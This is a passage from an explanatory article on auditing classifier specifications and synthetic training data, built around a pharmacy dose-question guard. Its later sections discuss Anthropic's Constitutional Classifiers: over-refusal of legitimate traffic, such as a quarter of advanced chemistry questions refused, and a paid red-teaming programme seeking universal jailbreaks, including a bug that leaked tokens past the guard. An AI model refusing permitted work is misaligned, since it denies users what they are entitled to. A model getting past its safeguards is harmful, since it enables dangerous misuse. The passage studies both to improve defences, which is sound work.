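If a developer can write the rules as formulas, a program called a solver can search every combination of facts for a clash. Let P mean that a question asks for a dose for a particular person, L that the leaflet answers it, and F that its label is "flag". The pharmacy's original rules become:

R1: P ⇒ F

R2: L ⇒ not F

The rules contradict each other if P and L can both be true, and they leave a gap if P and L can both be false. The solver finds both problems. The parent's question makes P and L both true, and the question about a dog makes them both false.

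A general consistency test would miss this contradiction. A solver counts a set of rules as consistent if at least one case satisfies all of them. A question about opening hours satisfies both R1 and R2 because neither applies to it. The developer therefore has to check separately whether each pair of opposing rules can apply to the same case.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, show that a consistent specification can still be wrong. They had a model translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas, then introduced a mistake into each requirement in turn and rechecked the whole set for contradictions each time. The solver found none in any of the 64 faulty sets. One of the original requirements was to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C, and even a version requiring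 the opposite passed the check. Hall and Eiers detected 63 of the 64 mistakes, but only by comparing each faulty requirement with the correct one, which the pharmacy can't do because it has no correct version of its specification.

Translation can also reveal ambiguity. Hall and Eiers translated each of the 64 requirements into a formula five times and used the solver to check whether the five formulas were equivalent. For 12 requirements, they weren't. One requirement covered flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another covered "200 to 400 mL/min", so the translations disagreed at 200 mL/min. The solver returns a case where two readings differ, which makes it easy to clarify the wording. A model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all the translations matched, but matching translations don't show that the engineers would have chosen that reading.

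A translation may also leave something out. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn policies into logic programs, and some of the programs had known gaps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) guards against this by numbering every requirement in the document and linking it to its formulas. This makes it easier to spot a requirement with no formula or a formula with no requirement.

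Logic has the same limits as a structured record. It suits Rule 1 well, but under Rule 2 a person or a model still has to decide whether a question is about fiction.

### A grid of case types

Comparing rules can't reveal a topic that no rule mentions. To find gaps, the pharmacists can list the ways in which customers' questions differ, combine them in a grid, and work out the label for each cell. A model can suggest the dimensions, much as BARRED's generator does, but the pharmacists will know of differences that the model doesn't. For questions about how much medicine to give, a small grid might look like this, with the deciding rule in brackets:

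| Who the medicine is for | No complication | Earlier dose mentioned | Another medicine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person listed in the table | Allow (1) | Flag (3) | Flag (3) |
| A pregnant woman | Flag (3) | Flag (3) | Flag (3) |
| An animal whose weight is given | Allow (1) or flag (3) | Flag (3) | Flag (3) |
| A character in a story | Allow (2) | Allow (2) | Allow (2) |

The grid again shows the problems with the dog's weight and the story about an early second dose. It also shows that a story bypasses every safeguard in Rule 1, including the one about other medicines.

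Customers also ask whether they can take a medicine at all, which gives the pharmacists twelve more cells. "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" doesn't ask how much, how often or how long, so it isn't a dose question under the definition, and Rule 4 allows it. The same is true of the other eleven cells. The pharmacists thought a second medicine was enough reason to flag a dose question, so they would surely want to consider it here too.

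Rule 4 makes this gap harder to find. It allows every question that the other rules don't cover, so every question has a label and a search for unlabelled cases finds nothing. A catch-all rule like this one labels cases that nobody thought about, so when a specification has one, the pharmacists should pay most attention to the cells it labels.

These two dimensions and the two types of question make 24 cells, but adding 5 age groups and 30 medicines would make 3,600. A program can fill in the labels if the facts are in fields, and a model can fill in the rest, so people only have to look at the surprising cells. But someone still has to choose the dimensions, and a grid with no column for breastfeeding won't show that the rules omit it.

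### When every model makes the same mistake

Most of these checks rely on models to detect problems, and the models may misread the specification in the same way. If two models both take "a particular person" to exclude an unnamed six-year-old, they will assign the same label and the pharmacists will never see the question.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models, two that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they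 came from different companies.

Agreement above chance is easy to reach here, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably cluster on them too. If the answer key has an error, the best models will all be marked wrong for the same answer. But a check on a specification needs to catch tempting misreadings, so the result is still evidence against treating agreement as proof. Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies to reduce shared bias, and these findings suggest that this helps less than one would hope.

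Newer work on models as judges supports this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per pair. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel.

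A standard formula explains why adding more judges doesn't help. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then n judges are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent judges. As n grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.3 independent ones.

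When different models make the same errors, the cause may be the specification rather than the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that large language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a small model built for making decisions. Possible causes include literal reading, similar training, and unwritten conventions that the human graders followed, but the data couldn't separate them. If unwritten conventions caused the errors, a better model wouldn't help, because the information isn't in the specification.

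According to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), disagreement between models is strong evidence that something needs a closer look, while agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Models are good at finding cases worth discussing, but people who know the specification's purpose have to decide those cases.

Those people need to know the specification's intent, which is different from being trained on the document. In Berlin and Swanda's study, three annotators who worked from the full specification disagreed about criminal intent in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three models disagreed in 84. Hired annotators may therefore be a poor check on a long document. The pharmacists' job is instead to choose the label they would want, ideally before they see which label the rules give.

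The pharmacists can't judge thousands of questions, so they should start with the mismatches, the examples from the pairwise check and the surprising cells of the grid. These were all picked because something looked odd. Only a sample of the questions on which every model agreed can reveal a misreading that all the models share. If a misreading affects 2% of those questions, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one affected question. If it affects 0.2%, the chance is only 18%, and the pharmacists would do better to take a few questions from each cell of the grid.

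Sampling is still a slow way to find the outdated entry for the cough medicine. If the table covers 300 medicines and customers rarely ask about this one, the pharmacists could judge hundreds of questions without seeing one about it. Comparing the table with the current leaflets line by line would be much faster.

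## Checking the generated data set

A good specification can still produce bad data, because the generator, the labeller and the augmentation program all make mistakes. Some faults in the specification are also easier to notice in thousands of labelled examples than in the rules themselves. In both cases, the pharmacy can fix the cause only if it knows how each example got its label.

### What to record for each example

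Take the past-tense version of the parent's question, which an augmentation program stored as "allow" although Rule 1 requires "flag". A useful record of the example would look like this:

```yaml
id: 48213
text: How much paracetamol should I have given my six-year-old?
label: allow
specification: version 4, hash 9f3c
requested_rule: 1
deciding_rule: 1
table_row: paracetamol, 6 years
generator: model B, prompt 12
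labeller: none (label copied from parent)
parent: 40977
change: past tense
```

The record shows that no person or model judged this sentence. A pharmacist who spots the error can list all the other past-tense paraphrases and check them. If the parent example was also mislabeled, she would look up the examples that share its rule and table row.

The requested rule is the one the generator was told to illustrate, and the deciding rule is the one the labeller applied. If examples requested for one rule are often labelled under a different one, the generator may not be following its instructions, or the rules may overlap.

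A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone edits even one character. *Narrow Decision Models* identifies each version of its labelling rules by a hash, so nobody has to remember to update a version number. The pharmacy's hash should cover both the rules and the dose table, because an outdated row in the table changes labels just as an outdated rule does.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows what happens without such records. RVL-CDIP is a popular collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, memos and invoices. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, and nobody documented who had assigned the labels. Larson and Leach had to base their criteria on what each category mostly contained, because it was too late to find out what the original labellers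 had intended. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking every label, and about 10.5% turned out to be wrong.

### Near-identical examples and missing ones

If two examples are almost the same but have opposite labels, somebody should read them both. A set of 10,000 examples has about 50 million pairs, so a program has to narrow them down. When Larson and Leach looked for duplicates, they first used a fast comparison of numerical summaries to find the ten most similar candidates for each document, then compared those candidates in detail.

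Some of these pairs are labelled correctly. "How much paracetamol can I give my six-year-old?" and "How much paracetamol can I give my dog?" differ by one word, and the pharmacists want opposite labels for them. Pairs like this are some of the most useful in the data set. The pharmacy can use provenance to group the pairs by deciding rule. If dozens of pairs have one label decided by R1 and the other by R2, with no relevant difference in the wording, the rules probably contradict each other. An isolated pair under a single rule is more likely to come from a labeller's mistake.

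This check should come before any removal of duplicates. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) removed generated texts that were too similar, using an estimate of Jaccard similarity with a threshold of 0.4. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The questions about the child and the dog share seven of nine distinct words, which gives 0.78, so a filter like theirs would delete one of the two questions, along with any evidence of a contradiction.

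Duplicates also make the number of examples for each rule misleading. Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed, partly because so much of it was repetitive. The pharmacy should therefore count distinct examples for each rule and label after all filtering. A rule may have no examples for a simple reason, such as a generator that refuses to write about overdoses, or because an earlier rule always applies first.

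A rule may have plenty of distinct examples, but only easy ones. Lago and colleagues trained classifiers and recorded the probability they assigned to each example's label after each round of training. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. In two classification tasks, most of the generated sets were easier to learn than the human-written ones, and asking for ambiguous examples had no consistent effect.

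If the classifier learns all the examples for one rule almost immediately, the pharmacists should read a few of them to see whether they all describe the same obvious case. They should also check examples where the classifier has low confidence, since conflicting labels may be the cause. High confidence isn't evidence that a label is right, because a wrong rule can be as easy to learn as a correct one.

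### Labels that a program can guess from the surface

A classifier can also learn a rule easily because the rule's examples share an irrelevant feature. In RVL-CDIP, lawyers had stamped identification codes on about 92% of the pages. Larson and Leach trained a classifier only on features of these codes, and it chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. When they erased the codes, a leading document classifier's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points.

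Generated data has its own stamps, such as a phrase that one prompt always produces or a leftover template marker. The provenance record could become one too if any of it ended up in the text, so the pharmacy should keep the record separate from the text.

The test for such shortcuts in *Narrow Decision Models* has these steps:

1. Train a simple classifier on surface features only, and measure how often it guesses the label of new examples.
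2. Shuffle the labels at random and repeat the training many times. This gives the range of scores that chance alone produces.
3. Compare the real score with that range. A higher score means that the surface features carry information about the label.
4. Plant a shortcut on purpose and check that the test finds it.

Suppose the pharmacy tests this on 1,000 new questions, half of them labelled "flag". With shuffled labels, nearly all the scores should be between 47% and 53%. If length and punctuation alone give 61% on the real labels, the generator probably writes longer questions for one class. To check that the test is sensitive enough, the pharmacy could add "just wondering" to a fifth of the flagged questions. A classifier that learned this phrase, and answered "allow" whenever it was missing, would score 60%. If the test still found nothing, its earlier clean results would be little evidence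 that the data was clean. The same test would have caught the language error in HaloGuard's early data if its features had included the text's writing system.

Some features should predict the label. Mention of an earlier dose is a good reason to flag a dose question, so the pharmacy has to exempt that feature from the test. *Narrow Decision Models* allows such exemptions for one label at a time, and only if the labels of examples that share the feature can be predicted from the full text but not from surface information. At the pharmacy, some questions that mention an earlier dose are about characters in a story and have the label "allow". A classifier should have to read these questions to tell them from real requests, because their length shouldn't be enough to separate them.

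The wording of the deciding fact also needs to vary. Softplan's design calls for training data that expresses each fact in many ways. If every parent in the generated data writes "an hour ago", the classifier may miss a parent who writes "I gave her a spoonful at lunch".

A template can also seem to belong to another class. The pharmacy might write this one for Rule 1: "Her fever is back. How much {medicine} for a {age}-year-old?" The record behind it contains no earlier dose, but many readers would assume there was one. Softplan checks templates against a classifier trained on other templates, which would catch a single template with this flaw. But if most of the pharmacy's templates had the same flaw, the classifier would learn the error and accept them all.

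None of these safeguards tests whether the rules are right. The Softplan team warns that a scoring rule that doesn't match an institution's practice will be "applied faithfully and wrongly".

### Fitting rules to the labels

The pharmacy can also work backwards from the labels to the rules they seem to follow. Rass and Dallinger (2025), in *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, developed a way to do this for data in tables. They write if-then rules before looking at the data, for the same reason that scientists state a hypothesis before an experiment. Each rule becomes a function fⱼ, whose value depends on how well a record x fits the rule's conditions and on what the rule predicts. A regression then estimates a weight β for each rule:

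prediction = β₀ + β₁f₁(x) + β₂f₂(x) + … + βₘfₘ(x)

Their fitting method, the LASSO, penalises large weights, so rules that explain little end up with weights of zero. A significance test removes rules that could have kept a nonzero weight by chance. A script then searches for pairs of rules with the same conditions but different conclusions, and for rules whose conclusion changes when a condition is added.

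Rass and Dallinger tested their program on invented salary data in which women had less experience and therefore earned less. The program had no information about this bias, but it found the rule "if gender is female, then salary is low". It also found that people of a third gender generally earned medium salaries but earned high ones under a particular hiring manager. Rass and Dallinger had built a preference of this kind into the data.

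Apparent contradictions can be harmless, though. In real data on Boston house prices, medium air pollution predicted both low and very high prices, probably because the neighbourhoods differed in other ways. The results also depend heavily on the size of the LASSO penalty. At some settings, the rule about women's salaries appeared directly, and at others it had to be inferred from several more complicated rules.

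The pharmacists would learn the most from testing rules that don't come from the specification. They could add a field for whether the current leaflet restricts a medicine to adults, then write the rule "if the patient is a child and the medicine is for adults only, then flag". A negative weight would show that the labels contradict this rule, and the pharmacists could then easily find the cough medicine. If they only tested rules copied from the specification, the labels would fit those rules well and the pharmacists would miss the outdated table.

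To find the records behind a suspicious rule j, Rass and Dallinger calculate the rule's share of the total for each record i:

ρᵢⱼ = |βⱼfⱼ(xᵢ)| / Σₖ |βₖfₖ(xᵢ)|

They then inspect the ten records with the highest values. They call this a heuristic with no statistical foundation, but it is useful for finding patterns that no rule in the specification mentions, which a provenance record can't identify.

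### Why tools for finding label errors miss a wrong rule

*Confident Learning* (2019) describes the best-known automatic check for wrong labels, also called confident learning, and uses it to find label errors in data sets such as ImageNet and Amazon Reviews. The method divides the data into parts and trains several models, each without one of the parts, so that every example gets a prediction from a model that never trained on it. For each class, it averages the probability that the models give to that class over the examples labelled with it, and uses this average as a threshold. If the examples labelled "allow" have an average "allow" probability of 0.9, then a question labelled "flag" with an "allow" probability of 0.95 is probably mislabelled.

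This works well for slips, because the models learn the right answer from the rest of the data. It fails when the rest of the data has the same error. Suppose 60 questions about the cough medicine all have the label "allow", and the pharmacy divides its data into four parts. Each model trains on about 45 of these questions, learns the wrong rule, and confidently predicts "allow" for the other 15, so none of them looks suspicious. If the labeller had slipped once and given the correct label, "flag", the tool would report that example as the error.

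RVL-CDIP had a similar problem. Some of its pages contain only a notice that the image isn't available online. These pages belong to no category, but most were labelled as advertisements. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. Eleven of the 54 had other labels, so a tool that looks for disagreement between labels and predictions would flag those 11 and miss the other 43.

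Larson and Leach also ran confident learning with eleven models on the whole test set, where their own review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages. Depending on the model, confident learning found only 10.5% to 22.8% of these labels. The most accurate model found the fewest, presumably because it had learned the mistaken conventions best. Many errors followed a convention. For example, 84% of the relabelled "letters" were really memos. Confident learning was still much better than picking pages at random, since 40% to 57% of the pages it flagged had a wrong or doubtful label.

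*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) found that confident learning misses many mislabelled examples because it favours precision over recall. Newer tools may do better on particular data, but *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) found no method that was best in every situation.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, deal with a different weakness. A model that trains for long enough memorises its wrong labels, and its predictions then agree with them. In their image experiments with 8% to 58% wrong labels, a fully trained model disagreed with at most 1.9% of its training labels. Li and colleagues look instead at the gradient g, which describes how training on an example would change the model's internal weights. Memorising a label makes the gradient smaller but largely preserves its pattern, so they divide out the size:

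q = |g| / (sum of the entries of |g|)

The check then gives the example the label of the class whose average pattern is closest, recalculates q, and reports an error if the new label fits better than the old one. On one benchmark, it took 14 seconds, compared with about 23 minutes for confident learning. Across eleven noisy data sets, 94% of the labels it reported as errors were wrong, compared with 85% for confident learning, although it reported fewer errors overall.

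For a guard with only two classes, the formula gives the same q under both labels, so the test only checks which class's average pattern is closer. Those averages are computed from the labels being tested, so a wrong rule that covers many examples shifts the average towards the examples it mislabels. Even with more classes, the method misses many plausible errors, which are the usual kind in a specification. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 97% of the labels that the researchers had changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one.

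### What a consensus filter hides

Many pipelines also discard or rewrite examples on which model judges disagree. BARRED rewrites an example until two judges accept the label chosen for it. This can remove evidence about the specification, as in one of the cases Mazza and Levi publish.

The rule covers a user who "repeats or rephrases the same message 3 times". The chosen label was 0, for a conversation that doesn't reach the limit. In the generated conversation, a customer asks about parlays, which combine several smaller bets called legs. He or she asks whether adding legs increases the payout, whether adding legs decreases it, and whether removing legs decreases it. The judges had to decide whether opposite questions count as repeats. They voted 0 and 1 in the first round, and each switched sides in the second, so the disagreement didn't simply come from one judge being stricter.

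The generator then rewrote the conversation. It dropped the question about whether adding legs decreases the payout and ended with one about cashing out a bet early. Only two of the three questions are now similar, so the label is right whether or not opposites count as repeats. This made the training data cleaner, but nobody decided whether the policy should count opposites as repeats. The finished classifier will still have to label conversations in which a real customer asks a question and then asks the opposite.

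A model had already answered this question during generation. Under the dimension value behind the example, swapping in a word with the opposite meaning should not count as a repetition. The rule doesn't include this, and there is no sign that anyone asked the people who wrote the rule. The limit is also unclear. Mazza and Levi describe label 0 as three repetitions or fewer, but the rule applies from the third. By their description, the original conversation should get a 0 even if all three questions were the same. The description may be careless shorthand, but a labeller that followed it would mislabel every conversation with exactly three repetitions.

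The paper prints three other rejected examples. In one, the judges also never agreed, this time about whether describing the symptoms of conjunctivitis is health advice, and the generator solved the problem by removing the symptoms. Both judges ended up rejecting the labels on the other two, the conversation that gave out technicians' positions and a plan that relied on a tool the assistant didn't have. The generator had made a real mistake in each. Four examples chosen by the researchers can't establish a pattern, but it makes sense that lasting disagreement more often indicates a problem with the rule, while unanimous rejection more often indicates a mistake by the generator.

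The pharmacy should therefore log every rejected example with its rule, its intended class, each judge's votes and reasons, and the version that replaced it. If 30 rejections under Rule 1 all involve parents who only imply an earlier dose, the pharmacists need to decide how the rule applies to such cases. They can then add the answer to the specification as a borderline example and return the rejected texts to the data with the right labels. High agreement on the remaining examples doesn't show how clear the rules are, because the filter has already removed every disagreement.

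BARRED's much weaker results without a filter suggest that the filter is still worth having. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rose by 11.5 points on average when they retrained without the examples their tool reported. Training on disputed examples with arbitrary labels would do more harm than good, and keeping them in a separate log takes very little effort.

### How many examples to check by hand

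Eventually, people have to read some of the data. Suppose the pharmacists check 300 random examples and find no errors. If a share p of the labels were wrong, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.01. The pharmacists can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong.

That sounds reassuring, but a rule can be completely wrong and still affect less than 1% of the data. If one rule supplies 0.5% of the examples and all of its labels are wrong, the probability that 300 random checks include none of them is:

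0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

The pharmacists would miss the faulty rule 22% of the time, and they would need about 600 random checks to bring this down to 5%. If the specification has 50 rules, they could instead check ten examples for each rule. This takes 500 checks and is certain to include ten from the faulty rule, but it requires a record of which rule decided each label. For Rule 1, the pharmacists should also spread their checks across the rows of the dose table, since the rule can be right for paracetamol and wrong for the cough medicine.

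Checking ten labels per rule will expose a rule that is always wrong, but can miss one that is wrong only some of the time. If 10% of a rule's labels are wrong, there is a 35% chance that all ten checked labels will be correct. To estimate the error rate of the whole data set from such a sample, the pharmacists must weight each rule's result by its share of the data, or rare rules will count too much.

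Reading many examples of one rule together may also reveal inconsistencies that are not visible in a few documents. Larson and Leach first estimated RVL-CDIP's error rate from a sample of 16,000 training documents. Their later review of all the training data found a rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher, more than sampling error would explain. One possible reason for the difference is that the full review exposed more of these inconsistencies. For instance, the reviewers noticed that press releases were split between the news article and presentation categories only after seeing many of them.

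Even a large sample does not help if the reviewer only checks whether each label follows the written rule. She would look up the cough medicine in the attached table, find a children's dose, and approve all ten examples. She should first use the current leaflet to decide what the pharmacy ought to do, and only then look at the rules or the stored label.

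## Testing the classifier on evidence the specification did not produce

A classifier that scores 98% on questions generated and labelled from its own specification has learned what that specification says, including mistakes such as the pharmacy's outdated dose table.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI safety evaluations as scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. By that standard, such a test measures agreement with the written labels, and showing that the classifier does what the pharmacists want requires evidence from another source.

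### High scores on wrong labels

Let A be the share of test questions on which the classifier matches the written label, and e the share of written labels that differ from the intended ones. With two classes, the classifier gives the intended answer when it matches a correct label or disagrees with an incorrect one. Its true accuracy is therefore between A − e and 1 − |e − (1 − A)|. If A is 98% and e is 25%, the true accuracy is between 73% and 77%.

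Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, study training data for uses such as defence and disaster response, where a model has to recognise rare objects in images. They added systematic errors to the training labels, and performance fell as the errors increased. When they also put the same errors into the validation labels, the models still seemed to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong.

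The paper doesn't name the data set or the model, so 25% is one result, not a general limit. But the cause doesn't depend on images. When a test shares a consistent error with the training data, the classifier scores higher by learning that error. Random errors wouldn't have this effect, because the classifier can't predict which test labels will be wrong.

Shared errors can also mislead a team that is choosing between two classifiers. Cook and Klawa cite a 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues, which found that an average of more than 3% of the labels in benchmark test sets were wrong. Large models trained on noisy data often looked more accurate than small ones because they had learned to reproduce the systematic mistakes.

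A test from the specification is still worth running, because it is cheap and catches failures in training. If the classifier can't reproduce the written labels, there is little point in asking pharmacists to check it. An independent test can differ from this one in its questions, its labels or both:

| Test questions | Labels | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | From the specification | Rules the classifier failed to learn |
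| From customers | From the specification | Rules it can't apply to real wording |
| Generated | Pharmacists' own judgement | Rules that give the wrong answer |
| From customers | Pharmacists' own judgement | All of these, if the sample includes them |

### One classifier, two tests

Mazza and Levi tested their BARRED classifiers on both synthetic and human-curated questions, for four tasks. Their best classifier was a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, and they also tested the same model without the training:

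| Task | Trained, human test | Trained, synthetic test | Untrained, human test | Untrained, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 96% | 93% | 52% | 60% |
| Employees' privacy | 87% | 98% | 70% | 85% |
| Plans that follow instructions | 93% | 98% | 52% | 53% |
| Health advice | 89% | 99% | 80% | 91% |

The tests had only 112 to 200 questions each, so the three-point difference on repeated messages could easily be chance, and the five-point difference on plans is borderline. The differences on privacy and health are too large to be chance.

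Part of those two gaps arises because the synthetic questions were easier, as GPT-4.1's drop on the health tests suggested. The untrained GPT-4.1-nano also did better on the synthetic questions, by 15 percentage points on privacy and 11 on health, which are gaps as large in percentage points as the trained model's.

However, training removed most of the mistakes on the synthetic test and only about half of those on the human test. On health, the error rate fell from 9% to 1% on the synthetic test and from 20% to 11% on the human test. On privacy, it fell from 15% to 2% on the synthetic test and from 30% to 13% on the human test. This difference suggests that the classifier learned some things that hold only for generated questions.

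Scores may also depend on who wrote the questions. GPT-5-mini probably wrote both the synthetic tests and the training data, although the tests used new starting examples and dimensions. GPT-5-mini scored 94% on the synthetic health test and 73% on the human one, the largest drop of any model on that task. A person had verified every synthetic item, but reviewers may well accept a plausible label that is already attached to a question. The trained classifier did much better than GPT-5-mini on the human health test, though, so it hadn't simply copied that model's judgement.

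Some of the human tests are also more independent than others. The health questions came from an existing benchmark with its own labels. For the plans, an annotator copied 82 that followed the instructions and added a fault to each copy. This is a good test of whether the classifier can spot faults an annotator thought of, but real plans may have other kinds of faults.

### What real traffic showed

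Real users ask about things that nobody thought to put in a specification, so their messages are a good test of whether a classifier refuses too much. Anthropic has published four such figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, the first three from Sharma and colleagues and the last from Cunningham and colleagues:

| System | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | Share of traffic refused | About 44% |
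| Improved method, same constitution | False-positive rate on traffic | About 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers | Increase in refusals | 0.38 percentage points |
| 2026 system | Share of queries flagged | 0.05% |

The last figure is almost 900 times smaller than the first, but not all of that drop can be attributed to the specification. Between the prototype and the improved method, the team also greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of augmentation. The later chemical-weapons classifiers covered a narrower subject, and the 2026 system used a different design and newer models. No experiment tested these changes one at a time on the same traffic.

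The measures also differ. An increase in refusals excludes requests that Claude would have refused anyway, while a flag rate includes forbidden questions that the classifier was right to flag. Cunningham and colleagues describe the earlier 0.38 as a refusal rate and compare it with their 0.05%. Their own version of the older design, with its thresholds set for few refusals, refused 0.073% of traffic. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from something other than the new design. Two of their intermediate systems refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

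The 0.38 points also represent only about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, so chance alone could move the figure by about 0.17 points either way.

A flag rate sets an upper limit on the share of queries wrongly flagged. In the 2026 trial, that share was at most 0.05%, even if every flag was a mistake. The flag rate doesn't measure how many forbidden questions got through. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of 0% and miss every forbidden question.

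A low average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. The chemical-weapons classifiers, for example, had false-positive rates of 1.50% on MMLU chemistry and 26.05% on GPQA chemistry. Chemists with advanced questions make up a tiny part of Claude's traffic, so refusing a quarter of their questions would barely change the overall rate.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifier's limited capability, since it is a small model that may not understand graduate chemistry well enough to tell which parts are dangerous. The constitution could also be partly responsible. Its harmless half mostly describes everyday, industrial and school-level chemistry, so the generator may have written few harmless questions at GPQA's level. Training a more capable model on the same data would help separate the two explanations. If that model still flagged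 the GPQA questions, the team should look at the constitution.

### Paying people to get past the classifier

Ordinary traffic contains few serious attacks, so companies invite people to attack their systems, a practice called red teaming. Sharma and colleagues recruited attackers for the prototype through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. The team used usage logs and a survey to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

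All participants had the same ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. The team offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the reported method got answered.

A language model graded the answers against a rubric, a list of key points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the unguarded model's answers. Participants could usually submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try again. Because the rubric didn't come from the constitution, the test measured whether participants obtained harmful information rather than whether the classifier followed its rules.

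None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports.

To see what this might mean for a real attacker, Sharma and colleagues imagined a scientific process in which every step has to succeed. They assumed a 95% chance of success with detailed information and 50% with partial information. If the guard lets an attacker get detailed answers for 60% of steps and partial ones for the rest, as their best participant's results suggest, the chance of success per step is:

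0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over ten steps, this gives a 7% chance of completing the process, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model. The calculation leaves out the attacker's ability to ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

The grading probably overstated how useful many of the highest-scoring answers would be to an attacker, because they earned points through length or tangential detail. But the team paid participants once they reached half the detail, which gave them little reason to look for anything worse. The prototype also refused too much ordinary traffic to be deployed.

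The team later replayed a sample of the red teamers' queries on several systems. A model with no safety training successfully answered only about 16% of them, probably because the red teamers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Claude's ordinary safety training lowered this to 14%, the classifier for users' messages to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The improved classifiers did even better, but the red teamers had not designed their attacks to beat them.

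One report initially appeared to have found a universal jailbreak because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. The classifier had caught the answers, so testing it alone would not have revealed the error.

Sharma and colleagues' automated test of the chemical-weapons version included 5,681 attacks made with methods that the training data didn't use. The classifier for Claude's answers did better on these attacks than on familiar ones. The attacks were new to the classifier for users' messages, but the answers they produced weren't necessarily new to the classifier for answers, so the test may not have been independent of that classifier's training. Some of the attacks also seemed to make Claude write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

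Cunningham and colleagues repeated the human tests on four later systems, with eight target questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack answered more than five of them with at least half the detail:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
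| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is very little evidence. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between some rounds.

The choice of attackers matters at least as much. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak that got answers from the third system as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

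Automated testing may now be catching up with reward programmes. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding at least as much with an internal method as all its reward-programme participants found together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the programmes it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers since April. An automated attacker is useful in a retraining pipeline mainly because it can repeat its work on every new version of the classifier.

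Attackers who are given a list of forbidden questions test whether the existing rules hold, but they won't notice a missing rule. In Sharma and colleagues' test, more than 30 reports showed attackers getting past the classifier on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so the choice of questions affects the result even when the dangers are known. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that real attackers would need answered. The pharmacy could draw its questions from records of past medication mistakes, which might include cases its own rules don't cover, such as someone taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets.

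### Asking the assistant about its own conversations

The model that the classifier protects can provide another signal. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the case, and explains its assessment in one sentence. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

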